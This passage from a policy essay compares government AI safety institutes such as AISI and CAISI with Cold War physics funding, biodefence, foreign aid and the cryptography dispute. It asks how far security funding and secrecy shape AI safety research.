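In the early 1950s, defence agencies paid for almost all basic physics research at American universities, so they could make a branch of physics grow by funding it. AISI, with £60 million a year, has no such power over the main AI developers. Jarvis described a more balanced relationship, in which companies cannot match the government's classified intelligence and the government cannot match their engineers and speed. Kevles's view that physicists and the military depended on each other fits this better than Forman's view that sponsors redirected the field. But the dependence is now partly reversed, because Stanford's physicists needed government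 funding to build their accelerator, whereas AISI needs companies to let it use their models.

Forman's argument may still apply to university researchers, who rely on grants and cannot afford to train the largest models. But a researcher who loses a civil grant for work on reliability can join an AI company for a higher salary, an option few physicists had in 1954. A cut in civil funding might send people into industry without any of them turning to security work, and a list of government grants would not show where they had gone.

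Biodefence is a better guide to how civil agencies take on security work. NIAID stayed in the health department, as CAISI has stayed in NIST, and grant applicants had a reason to mention plague, just as AI researchers now have a reason to mention national security. But NIAID's biodefence budget grew about 39-fold in four years, far more than anyone has proposed for AISI or CAISI, so government money alone is less likely to redirect AI safety research as a whole.

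Anthrax bacteria were no deadlier in 2005 than in 2000, although the attacks of 2001 had shown that someone would use them. AI models, however, became more capable, and those of 2026 could find software flaws that those of 2023 could not. Some of the increase in research on AI misuse would therefore have been sensible under any government, so it is weaker evidence that politics distorted priorities than the increase in anthrax research was.

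Foreign aid resembles AI research most closely in how officials can justify civil work as security. The tradeoff differs because one experiment on persuasion can help both a health department and an intelligence agency, provided both can see the results, while a donor who spends £10 million in Malawi cannot also spend it in Pakistan. The evidence on aid is also much better. Arezki and colleagues could compare 20 donors over four decades, while government AI institutes have existed only since 2023 and do not report their spending under shared definitions.

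The cryptography dispute is a better comparison for AI on secrecy, because the NSA could influence publication without funding most of the research. But in 1980 the results belonged mainly to universities and the government. Today an AI developer can keep its own safety tests private without any request from a security agency, and a study of government secrecy alone would miss those tests.
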